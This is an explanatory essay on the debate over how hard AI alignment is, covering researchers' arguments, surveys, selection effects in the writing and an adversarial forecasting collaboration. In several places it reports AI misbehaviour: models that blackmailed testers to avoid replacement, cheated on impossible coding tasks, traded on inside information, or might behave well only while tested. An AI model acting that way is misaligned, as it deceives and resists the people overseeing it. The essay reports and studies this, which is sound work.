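MIRI thinks tests would not reveal the problem, because a system capable of seizing power would know to behave well until it had the chance. Developers usually improve AI by letting it fail and fixing what went wrong, but with a superintelligence they would have to succeed on the first try that mattered.

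Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at the AI company Anthropic that stress-tests its alignment work, is less pessimistic than MIRI. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". He discusses the difficulty of alignment using a scale from Chris Olah, another Anthropic researcher, that runs from trivial problems through the steam engine and the Apollo programme to P versus NP. Hubinger thinks alignment could well be as hard as the Apollo programme, but is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP.

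He worries mainly because all the evidence so far comes from the easy version of the problem. People can still read what a model did and judge whether it was acceptable, but they won't be able to once models do things too complex for them to follow. The misaligned models people have found were also bad at hiding their misalignment.

In 2024 Hubinger listed three ways in which training could go wrong. He gave a 5–10% chance of catastrophe from training a model to predict text, which is the first stage of building a language model. He gave a 10–15% chance that later training would accidentally favour a misaligned personality. He gave 20–25% for training on long real-world tasks such as running a company, because these reward an AI for gaining money and influence. By 2025 he had cut the figure for text prediction to 1–5%, since larger models had not developed goals of their own at that stage.

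Someone who counted his arguments would have noted that he had nearly lost one of the three, but this makes little difference to his case. If the three dangers are independent, the midpoints of the 2024 ranges give a 37% chance that at least one is catastrophic. Lowering only the figure for text prediction reduces this to 34%.

### Why alignment might be easier

In 2023, the alignment researcher Quintin Pope put the chance of doom at about 5%. His *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (Pope, 2023) responds point by point to a podcast interview with Yudkowsky. It cites the economist Robin Hanson's observation that small groups with surprising beliefs develop their own vocabulary, which sceptical outsiders seldom bother to learn, so the outsiders attack the conclusion without addressing the detailed arguments.

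Yudkowsky pictures the range of possible minds as a giant sphere, with all humans in one tiny corner. Pope replies that developers draw from only part of the sphere, because few training methods produce capable systems and developers apply them mostly to text that people wrote. He argues that the results should therefore resemble people more than Yudkowsky's picture suggests.

Pope also thinks we can learn almost nothing about AI training from evolution. Evolution could shape only how people learn and what they find rewarding, and early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so they could not have come to value it. AI training adjusts a system's values and thinking directly, and the system will presumably have a concept of human values during training. If Pope is right, MIRI loses its best-known analogy, but its argument that tests cannot reveal a superintelligence's goals is unaffected.

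Later optimists could point to how models had behaved. Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Alignment will happen by default*, argues that models have become better at following their developers' intentions as training has intensified. He discusses an experiment in which a model working as a stock trader, under pressure from its managers, traded on inside information. The model almost never did this when its instructions strongly discouraged it. He concludes that the model had been trying to do what it thought its managers wanted.

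Readers disputed his account in the comments. One said models regularly invent quotations for him. Another cited Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5, in which the model cheated on 35% of impossible programming tasks despite instructions to report such tasks.

Perhaps the strongest optimistic case came from Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he describes how the company measures alignment. One AI system tries to provoke a model into misbehaving, for instance by telling it that it is about to be shut down, and another judges the result. Anthropic's models improved markedly on this measure between May and November 2025. Some earlier models had blackmailed people in tests to avoid being replaced, but this kind of misbehaviour fell to almost zero after Anthropic added some fairly simple training material.

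Leike agrees with Hubinger that nobody has solved alignment for systems whose actions people can't understand. He is still optimistic because he thinks people only need to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. That AI can then work out how to align superintelligence. A reader objected that human science corrects itself because different researchers make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model would tend to make the same ones.

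Leike's essay is hard to assign to a side, because its title says alignment is not solved and its subtitle says it "increasingly looks solvable". Hubinger's title sounds pessimistic, but his view of current models is close to Leike's. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026) similarly argues that more capable models have also been better aligned, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Sorting these texts by title would give "hard" a larger lead than the writers' disagreement supports.

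The writers' jobs give them different reasons to write. MIRI exists largely because its staff think the problem is serious, while Leike and Hubinger work for a company that sells AI. Garriga-Alonso warned that people who work on a problem have an incentive to make it seem bigger. He quit his AI safety job a month after his essay appeared and told Transformer that there was "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work.

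### How many of the arguments are distinct

In *Against doom and pause AI*, the pseudonymous writer SE Gyges (2026) compiled a reading list against the view that AI will inevitably kill everyone. Gyges tried to leave out overlapping material, reasoning that having many arguments is no merit in itself. The list still names 17 essays and posts, ten of them by one blogger, Beren Millidge. Judging by their titles and Gyges's comments, six are mainly about policy, timing or why people believe in doom. That leaves 11 about alignment, two of which respond to the same counting argument.

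There are also fewer independent arguments for difficulty than published ones. MIRI divides the problem into "outer" and "inner" alignment and credits the distinction to earlier work by Hubinger and his co-authors, so its text and his 2025 essay are not independent. But they use "outer alignment" differently. MIRI means choosing the right goal for an AI, while Hubinger means the problem of supervising systems smarter than their supervisors. A reader who counted labels would treat these as one argument, although one could be right and the other wrong.

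Many of the arguments for difficulty also share the premise that people will be unable to check what a superintelligence is doing or why. Suppose that each argument has a 35% chance of being sound. If the arguments are independent, the chance that at least one is sound is 88% with five arguments and 99% with ten. But suppose they all need a premise that has a 70% chance of being true, and each independently has a 50% chance of being sound if the premise holds. Each argument still has a 35% chance of being sound, but the chance that at least one is sound is only 68% with five arguments and cannot exceed 70% with any number.

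The optimists also share a premise. Pope, Garriga-Alonso and Leike all expect future systems to develop gradually enough from current ones that today's methods, or improved versions, will keep working. If a more capable system behaved well only because it recognised tests, much of Leike's and Garriga-Alonso's evidence would weaken at the same time. Leike considered this possibility. His team removed training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 better at recognising tests, and the model became less aware of tests and behaved better.

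Even people who agree that alignment is hard disagree about why. *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* notes that many of them think most safety research misses the hard part, but they agree less about what the hard part is. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that they have no standard argument to respond to. They have a stake in the dispute, since their critics say the work of their company, Mechanize, will destroy the world.

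*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* lists premises shared by the different versions of the argument for doom, including that superintelligence will pursue goals, that training will give it goals people did not want, and that it will hide them. Its author considers the variety normal in a young field, but also a reason to be wary of giving doom a high probability. That wariness seems sensible, because several arguments for a conclusion support it more strongly than one only if each is plausible by itself, and here the people who accept the conclusion often reject one another's arguments.

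### What other AI researchers think

Most AI researchers don't write about alignment, and they are less worried than those who do. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and received 111 responses. Respondents rated how much they agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers gave an average rating of 1.6, academics 3.3 and people in industry 3.6.

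The figure for safety researchers probably comes from seven people, because every average Field reports for them is a multiple of one-seventh. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study.

Field also asked how well people knew certain concepts from the alignment literature, including instrumental convergence (the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same things, such as resources and not being switched off). Only 21% knew at least a fair amount about it. People who knew more about it were less inclined to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The gap was bigger on whether we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Among people who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems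 that are more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can, compared with 41% of the others.

Field suggests that sceptics may simply be unfamiliar with alignment research. But in the survey by Grace and colleagues, 55% of those asked attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Field's data give this second view a little support, because the most concerned participants knew slightly less about standard machine learning.

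Low response rates make all these figures uncertain. In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The share among all 1,090 people would be 8% if everyone who didn't reply disagreed, and 98% if they all agreed. Neither extreme is plausible, but we can't narrow the range from the replies alone.

Field describes this response rate of about 10% as in line with similar surveys, including the one by Grace and colleagues. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2019 survey of AI researchers, which got replies from about 20%, and a 2022 survey of computational linguists, which got replies from about 5%. They found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is reassuring, but the more worried researchers in each group could still have been more likely to reply.

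Their survey is also three years old. AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer figures in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that the results of a 2024 survey would be out soon.

### Learning or self-selection

The link between familiarity and concern could exist because reading the alignment literature makes researchers more concerned, or because researchers who are already concerned are more likely to read it. The same two kinds of explanation apply to belief in God among philosophers of religion. The table shows both possibilities for 100 invented researchers, 20 of whom read the alignment literature.

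| | Worried at first | Who reads | Who changes their mind | Worried readers | Worried non-readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 30 | 6 worried and 14 unworried people, by chance | 6 unworried readers | 12 of 20 | 24 of 80 |
| Self-selection | 36 | 12 worried and 8 unworried people | Nobody | 12 of 20 | 24 of 80 |

Under either explanation, a survey taken afterwards would find that 60% of readers and 30% of non-readers were worried. To distinguish the explanations, a researcher has to choose what each person reads, or survey the same people before and after the reading.

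Field did both on a small scale. Each participant got one of four short texts at random. Three warned about advanced AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the texts had similar effects. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also tested only a few minutes of reading, which is weak evidence about what years of working in the field might do.

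Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, found a clearer change. Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanently disempower humanity if companies went largely unimpeded.

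| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers can evidently change their minds when they hear the case, at least for an evening. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. The change is only weak evidence that the case is sound, since the students in the lawsuit experiments leaned towards whichever side they had heard.

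Before the talk, familiarity with the arguments made no significant difference to people's estimates. This is more surprising, because if learning about the arguments makes people worry, those who knew them well should have started higher than the newcomers. Self-selection probably explains this. The audience's median estimate was already about 50%, while AI researchers gave 5% on a similar question in 2023, so even the newcomers were unusually worried. By the end of the evening, those who knew the arguments best gave lower estimates than the newcomers, the reverse of the pattern in Field's survey.

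Field's measure of familiarity is also a problem, because all four alignment ideas on the questionnaire come from the writing of people who worry about alignment. One of them, "coherent extrapolated volition", is Yudkowsky's term for what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. A researcher who had never heard these terms but knew a lot about how language models acquire human values would have counted as unfamiliar with alignment. Field did not ask how well anyone knew the arguments that alignment is easy.

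## The dispute over what the imbalance in alignment writing shows

The forecaster Nuño Sempere argued in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023) that readers should discount the case for AI risk because one side had done most of the writing. Rob Bensinger, who worked on research communications at MIRI, disagreed in the comments. They were discussing existential risk, the danger that AI kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. That is a broader subject than the difficulty of alignment, but their points about how arguments come to be written apply to both.

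### A community on one side

Sempere put the chance of doom at about 10%, and thought that anyone who gave 70% or 80% for a catastrophe within our lifetimes was probably mistaken. He suspected that people he knew gave such high figures partly because of selection. A small, intelligent community had spent a lot of time producing convincing arguments that advanced AI is dangerous, and no community had put the same effort into arguing the other side.

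He also described how this affects newcomers, who each arrive with their own reason for doubt. An experienced member of the community can usually talk them out of it. If a hundred newcomers have a hundred different doubts and ten are sound, the community may still win all hundred conversations, because nobody considers the ten sound doubts together.

Sempere quoted a casual discussion among members of Samotsvety, his forecasting group, who compared the imbalance to Christian apologetics. There are many more full-time apologists than full-time critics of apologetics, so even a fair-minded apologist will feel that the arguments favour her side. People who find the case for AI risk absurd seldom spend years as dissidents in the field and instead do something else, as in Trammell's account of how people drop out of long arguments. If asked for their reasons as they left, they would probably give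 weak ones, to which the community has good answers. The forecasters thought these people might have a far more competitive case if they had to work on their reasons for years.

The forecasters concluded that readers should expect someone on the larger side to say the arguments clearly favour it, whether or not that side is right. They didn't conclude that the worried side was wrong. One recalled that defenders of evolution had similar stocks of ready answers to creationist arguments, and the defenders were right.

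People have since written some of the missing sceptical case. Pope's *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, a long technical post, came out in the same year as Sempere's. But Pope worked on alignment, and one of the first commenters asked for more posts like it from machine learning researchers outside the community. Another sceptic, a mathematician who had given up on AI safety as a career, posted an account of the biases that had made the risk seem real. The mathematician offered to write up the arguments for doubt if anyone was interested, and several readers said they were. People who leave a field may need that sort of encouragement to explain why.

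### Bensinger's replies

Bensinger thought the selection argument had little force. He pointed out that we would also see many arguments for AI risk if the arguments were visibly correct and people shared them for that reason. This is true, but Sempere's case is about how many arguments there would be if they were wrong. If an able community would have produced a large literature either way, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the number of arguments is little evidence for either side.

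Bensinger's strongest reply was to a commenter called Sphor, who had compared a single hopeful post from MIRI with its much larger output about danger. Bensinger answered that writing a lot in favour of a claim can't be a reason for discounting it, or nobody with a strong case could ever make it. Any discount has to come from a model of the arguers, or of whatever led them to argue. This is consistent with the effort model, in which a count has no likelihood ratio until the reader specifies how hard each side searched. But Sempere had offered a rough model of the arguers, noting that MIRI paid Bensinger to communicate its research and that no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" paid anybody to answer him.

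The hopeful post was Bensinger's list of reasons to worry less about AI. He cited it as evidence that MIRI was not hiding the other side, and said that people in his community were more inclined than apologists to look for flaws in their own arguments. In Dziuda's model, biased experts make concessions too, so one such list is weak evidence of how many reasons are still missing. It is better evidence against deliberate concealment, but Sempere denied alleging any, and said that no conspiracy is needed to explain why there are so many medieval proofs of God.

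Bensinger also warned Sempere that if a reader takes a shortage of counterarguments as a sign of filtering, and plenty of them as a sign that the author can't really be so worried, no one can convince him that the risk is high. Sempere replied that a proof, an experiment or a very compelling argument would still move him, and that he would discount only weak or fuzzy arguments. That policy is reasonable, although the two would disagree about which arguments are fuzzy.

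Bensinger thought people might have put more total effort into arguments against AI risk than into arguments for it, but that this effort was shallower, the kind that goes into winning an argument at the office or writing an opinion piece. If 10,000 people each spend half a day looking for a reason to dismiss the risk, they put in 20 working years in total, but none of them finds an argument that takes a month to work out, and thousands find the same easy one. Bensinger seems to have conceded more than he intended, because Sempere's forecasters were complaining about this lack of depth.

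### The thousandth argument and the tenth

Bensinger also argued that uneven effort matters less as a debate gets older. Even if one side searches ten times as hard, he said, this makes much less difference when people are looking for the thousandth new argument than for the tenth, because by then few are left to find.

This table tests the idea with a hypothetical case in which each side has 50 arguments to find, one side always searches ten times as hard as the other, and every argument is equally easy to find.

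| Share of its arguments the smaller side has found | Found by the smaller side | Found by the larger side | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| 10% | 5 | 33 | 28 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 90% | 45 | 50 | 5 |

The lead in published arguments for AI risk eventually shrinks, but it more than triples first. It becomes small only once the sceptics have found most of their own arguments, and a thousandth argument for AI risk would not show whether they have. Their search was clearly unfinished in 2023, since much of their later case depends on how models behaved after that date.

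### Incentives and a change of mind

Bensinger then went through the incentives of each group that might write about AI risk. He thought academics had reason to sound respectable and mostly ignore the subject, while journalists gained from both wonderful and terrible predictions. Among the technology enthusiasts from whom MIRI emerged, optimism about fast progress won approval. Around 2010, effective altruists, who try to do good as efficiently as possible, had reason to avoid a topic that sounded so strange. By 2023 their main funders were very worried about AI, so members gained by giving the risk a moderate probability, lower than MIRI's. Machine learning researchers had financial and social reasons to say their work was safe. Bensinger considered this the most important bias because they far outnumbered people working on AI risk. He guessed that, overall, incentives pushed intellectuals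 slightly towards producing arguments against AI risk.

But an incentive to play down a risk is not always an incentive to write about it. Bensinger himself said that the wish to seem moderate leads many machine learning researchers to avoid the subject. If it does, the bias he describes reduces the number of sceptical essays, and a count of published arguments will understate how common scepticism is among researchers. He also suspected that they keep quiet because they have no strong rebuttal. Their silence fits that explanation and Sempere's about equally well.

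Bensinger had a better argument from MIRI's own history. Yudkowsky and his colleagues founded it to bring about advanced AI as quickly as possible, but within a few years Yudkowsky concluded that AI was dangerous by default. MIRI lost support as a result. According to Bensinger, its first big donor, Peter Thiel, lost interest when he found the staff too gloomy. Bensinger did not think MIRI had more money in 2023 than it would have had if it had stayed optimistic.

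A conclusion is better evidence when someone reaches it against his own interests than when he was always going to reach it. But MIRI's change of mind dates from the early 2000s and involved a handful of people, and the staff who have joined since then knew what MIRI believed. We also hear about MIRI because it changed its mind. If 20 groups of enthusiasts each had an independent 5% chance of talking themselves into a groundless fear, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would do so.

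Some selection effects also count against Sempere's argument. People who decide that alignment is hopeless may leave the field, just as those who think it is easy do, and one commenter on LessWrong suggested raising estimates of its difficulty to allow for this. That would leave mostly researchers who find the problem serious but not impossible. Some worried writers also say that they withhold their best arguments, because explaining how easy it is to build a dangerous AI might help someone build one. Outsiders can't check how many such arguments exist or whether they are good.

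Bensinger concluded that selection usually means a reader has to spend a few more minutes on Google, since both sides' arguments are available. He is right about published arguments, but the forecasters were worried about arguments that nobody had written, which a search can't find.

### Round earths and insiders

A similar dispute broke out on LessWrong under Soares's post *Hashing out long-standing disagreements seems low-value to me* (2023). A commenter said that the forum had far more arguments for alignment being hard than for its being easy, and called this a selection effect. The commenter suggested that there might be 50 units of evidence for doom and 500 against, of which the forum had found 25 and 5. That is half of the evidence for doom and a hundredth of the evidence against it. If all the evidence were equally easy to find, forum users would have had to search about 70 times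 as hard for reasons to worry, and the commenter didn't show that they had.

Another commenter replied that arguments for a round earth are also easier to find than arguments for a flat one, and nobody takes this as a sign of bias. The first commenter answered that a mass of observations supports the round earth, and AI catastrophe has nothing comparable. Both were right. The example shows that a lopsided count can arise without bias. But nobody believes the earth is round because of a count, and people who think it is flat may well now write the most about its shape.

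In a third reply, a commenter argued from the position of an insider that once someone has examined the opposing arguments and found them unconvincing, the fact that other people believe them adds no further evidence. On this view, an outsider who can't tell who is right should be less confident, but has no reason to expect the insider to be less confident too. The commenter granted that this depends on the insider's reasoning being correct. It also depends on the insider having seen the best opposing arguments, which the first commenter doubted.

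Insiders can misread even the opposing arguments they have read. After Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in 2025, the philosopher William MacAskill reviewed it critically. Bensinger took him to be fairly relaxed about AI, although the review called the risk of an AI takeover "enormously important". Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, told Bensinger that MacAskill probably put the chance of a takeover at around 5% and considered the AI companies reckless. Bensinger admitted that he had been overconfident, but he still thought the review would mislead most readers. Shlegeris said that people at MIRI often make this mistake, hearing "this will probably be fine because of Y" as a claim that Y guarantees it. An insider who does that will find many opposing arguments too easy to dismiss.

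Soares's post is evidence that not every critic has left. He estimated very roughly that he had spent 205 hours trying to reach agreement with five people who saw the problem differently, about half of that time with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Their views didn't converge much. These critics knew MIRI's arguments well and stayed in the field, so the field was never as unanimous as the last group in Trammell's example. But they were hardly sceptics about AI risk itself. Sempere's forecasters observed that even the most sceptical well-known people in the field thought AI was a very big deal.

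Outsiders with good objections might keep them to themselves. One commenter in the same thread thought machine learning engineers saw little point in criticising a field that would carry on however well they criticised any one part of it. Another protested that MIRI would "throw a party and close up shop" if someone showed that advanced AI will have human-friendly values by default. That would be admirable, but it would also mean that MIRI can only ever publish on one side, because staff who became convinced that alignment was easy would stop writing while their existing essays stayed online. A third commenter doubted that MIRI would close, because less advanced AI systems might still kill everyone first. Someone else replied that MIRI would more likely stay open to help bring about advanced AI as soon as possible.

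### What each of them has to assume

The effort model shows how much the conclusion depends on these disagreements. Suppose there are 20 distinct arguments that alignment is hard and 5 that it is easy, and that a unit of effort yields an average of 0.2 arguments for the true side, as in the first section. The last two columns use different yields for the false side.

| Effort on "hard" and "easy" | False side yields half as many | False side yields nine-tenths as many |
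|---|---|---|
| 100 and 150 | about 5 million to 1 for "hard" | 13 to 1 for "hard" |
| 100 and 50 | about 220 to 1 for "hard" | 1.8 to 1 for "hard" |
| 200 and 25 | about 1,200 to 1 for "easy" | 7 to 1 for "easy" |

The first row follows Bensinger's suggestion that the sceptics may have put in more effort in total. In the second row, their shallow effort counts for only a third as much. The third row is a strong version of Sempere's claim, with eight times as much effort on the worried side.

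In the middle column, the reader's conclusion depends almost entirely on guesses about each side's effort, while in the last column the count is weak evidence regardless of effort. The last column is probably closer to the truth for conceptual arguments about systems that nobody has built, because experiments can't yet rule out the bad arguments.

Sempere doesn't need the third row, because he only has to show that the lead is weak evidence. It is no evidence at all if the worried side searched about five times as hard (in the middle column) or four times as hard (in the last). The count would give Bensinger real support only if the sceptics had searched nearly as hard and the truth were much easier to argue for. But he doesn't rely on the count, because he thinks the arguments are clear enough to judge on their merits. The two men are therefore partly talking about different readers. Bensinger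 has in mind a reader who can follow the arguments, while Sempere has in mind one who doubts that anyone can follow them reliably.

A reader who accepts that selection matters must still decide how much to discount for it. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, a forum user recalls estimating the chance of doom at 37.5% from a list of 11 claims, then cutting it to 3.38% to allow for biases and other outside factors. That cut divided the odds by about 17. A year later, the user called this method of adjustment "completely wrong". A reader who can choose any discount can reach any answer, though the post doesn't show that the right discount is zero.

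Discounting may also change what people write. A commenter on Sempere's post who worked at the careers charity 80,000 Hours ended up near 5% after discounting the views of more worried people. The commenter feared that this habit encourages those people to give ever more extreme figures, since they know readers will discount them. Another commenter agreed that the incentive could exist but saw no sign of it in practice.

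### Lists of failures

In the model so far, the two sides have been treated alike, but it may be easier to list ways for alignment to fail than reasons for it to succeed, whether or not it will succeed. An engineer could fill a book with ways for an airliner to crash, even though flying is safe. The argument that flying is safe is much shorter and rests mostly on its safety record.

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* is a long numbered list of reasons to expect disaster. Nora Belrose, who co-wrote the reply to the counting argument about schemers, made a short case for optimism in a forum comment. Her case, which she called "super obvious", is that developers are trying very hard to align these systems, and that almost all the training data comes from people, so it is full of human values and concepts. This would add at most two arguments to a count, even if it were enough to settle the question.

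Suppose that both sides put in equal effort, and that imaginative people would find about 20 ways for alignment to fail if it is hard and 18 if it is easy. They would find fewer reasons for safety, about 2.5 if alignment is hard and 5 if it is easy. Published counts of 20 and 5 would then favour "easy" by about 2.4 to 1, even though "hard" has four times as many arguments. The list of failures is almost worthless as evidence because it would be nearly as long in either case. A reader who believes in this asymmetry should watch how many good reasons for safety appear and give little weight to how far they are outnumbered.

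A high standard for safety doesn't explain the length of Yudkowsky's list, because he writes that he would accept an AI that completed some crucial engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people. The asymmetry remains even with that low standard, since an essay about one way to fail seldom includes an estimate of how likely that failure is.

A long list can still be strong evidence of danger if any single item would be enough for disaster. Ten independent ways to fail, each with a 10% chance, give a 65% chance of failure. But if disaster requires five things to go wrong, and each has a 70% chance given the ones before, the chance of disaster is only 17%. Writers can present much the same material in either form. Sempere thought AI risk was mostly a chain of steps, and noticed that estimates built that way tend to be lower. He felt pressure from people around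 him to accept a post by Soares arguing that the step-by-step method is biased. Bensinger agreed with Soares that the method is not reliable in general, but said it went too far to claim that Soares had "debunked" the idea that AI risk is a chain of steps.

Sceptics can list arguments too. One commenter on Sempere's post pointed out that an AI attempting to take over could fail in many ways, since people might detect it, cut its power or deny it the laboratories it needed. But these are reasons to doubt that a catastrophe would happen, and they would apply even if alignment were impossible.

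### Who pays for the writing now

Both sides have received more money since 2023. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work at the time of the exchange, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025 and still supports the field. AI companies pay for much of the writing on alignment, including Leike's and Hubinger's. These companies gain if customers and governments believe their systems are safe, and perhaps also if people believe the problem is hard and that these companies are the ones to solve it.

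The AI industry has also begun to spend heavily on politics, on both sides of the debate over regulation. Leading the Future, which supports candidates who want light regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

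Political groups mostly buy advertising, and their disputes are about regulation, so they are not quite the paid opposition that Sempere said was missing. Tobacco companies paid for reviews of the question in dispute itself. A campaign against regulation can succeed without producing a single argument that alignment is easy, so it may greatly affect laws while barely changing the number of published arguments.

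Work on alignment can offer rewards besides money. The mathematician who gave up on AI safety already had interesting work and well-paid skills, and wrote that the field had offered cosmic significance, the chance that one person's work might decide whether the universe ends up full of happiness or empty. People who think alignment is easy don't get that reward for writing about it.

### Whether either has changed his mind

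Neither man seems to have withdrawn his view of the selection argument. Bensinger still works at MIRI and still wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence. Sempere now writes the newsletter of Sentinel, a forecasting group. The outlook on timing has changed most since their exchange. In 2023 Sempere gave a 40% chance that building advanced power-seeking AI would be possible and affordable by 2070. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that by November 2026 some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. If they are even roughly right, Sempere's 2023 figure was far too low.

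He was not alone in underestimating AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters (the people with the best records on geopolitical questions) and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

These errors weaken part of the selection argument. Sempere's forecasters had named three kinds of people whose doubts might be missing from the debate: neuroscientists who thought larger neural networks would never have the relevant abilities, engineers who expected slow progress, and policy specialists who thought AI would be safe by default. Events have counted against the first two groups. If they had spent years developing their arguments, readers in 2023 would have had more sceptical arguments and probably worse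 forecasts. Only the third group's doubt concerns alignment, and faster progress doesn't refute it. Leike and Garriga-Alonso have since argued for versions of it, but both had worked in AI safety, so they are not the people the forecasters had in mind.

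## Debates and tests that do not depend on who writes more

Sempere and Bensinger disagreed partly about arguments that nobody had written, which no count can include. A reader can also look at debates in which the two sides have to answer each other, or at whose predictions come true. Neither depends on how much each side has published, though both have other problems.

### Eight weeks of argument

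*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two specialists, and the concerned group had eleven specialists, recommended by effective altruists and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

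For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and by video call. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The table gives each group's median answers.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
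| Chance of catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Chance that AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The concerned group put the odds of catastrophe about 330 times as high as the sceptics did at the start, and still about 210 times as high at the end. Even this small change was partly due to events outside the project. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them credited the attention that AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

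The sceptics, whose side had published less, spent more than twice as many hours on the project as the concerned group, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. However, one reader noticed that the concerned group's own summary began with the point that human survival requires many things to go right, which the sceptics left out when they described the concerned position.

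Another reader went too far in arguing that failing to persuade people with such good forecasting records is an extremely strong sign that the case for AI risk isn't good enough. The institute had recruited people who disagreed strongly, so anyone the arguments had already won over was unlikely to be among the sceptics. The concerned group also rejected most of what the sceptics told them, so by the same test the sceptics' case wasn't good enough either. The reader anticipated this objection, saying that people who work on AI safety have more to lose by changing their minds. If so, their refusal to move is weak evidence against the sceptics' arguments, but the sceptics' refusal is still some evidence against the case for AI risk.

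The groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Only the disagreement about goals is directly about alignment, so the huge gap in their estimates doesn't measure how much they disagree about the difficulty of alignment. When the question covered a thousand years and a wider range of harms, the groups' odds differed by only a factor of about 1.6.

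The two groups also reasoned differently. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many species that died out after a more intelligent one arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. One commenter suggested that their position requires such arguments, because people who predict a break with the past have to explain why it will happen, while their opponents can just point to the past. If that is right, the concerned side will publish more theoretical arguments whether or not it is correct.

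### What would have changed their minds

The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their estimates the most, and preferred ones that would have answers by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

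Their example shows why even a good question closes so little of the gap. A sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and thinks a warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing. If it appears, her estimate rises to 3.4%, and if it doesn't, her estimate falls to 0.4%. She would have to see three independent signs of the same strength to reach about 29%, close to where the concerned group began.

The two groups were mostly waiting for different evidence. The questions whose answers would most change the concerned group's estimates were about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. The sceptics said that real demonstrations would persuade them where theory had not. Both groups also expected to change their estimates if their peers did, probably because they would take their peers' changes as a sign of new information.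 So if all 22 participants change their minds by 2030, that will be much weaker evidence than 22 independent changes of mind.

People can also agree on a crux and then disagree about whether it has happened. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked what it meant for an AI system to "avoid shutdown". It might mean renting servers from several companies and restarting any copy that someone switched off, or it might mean breaking into secure computing centres, which is much harder.

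The journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), refers in its subtitle to the "limits" of adversarial collaboration, where the original had "potential and pitfalls". The institute had seen the same lack of persuasion in a larger forecasting tournament in 2022. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that both sides in that tournament had greatly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a probability of only 9.7% to benchmark results that AI systems later achieved. This counts against the assumption that the world changes slowly, but it does little to settle whether AI systems will develop dangerous goals.

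### Three exchanges from 2026

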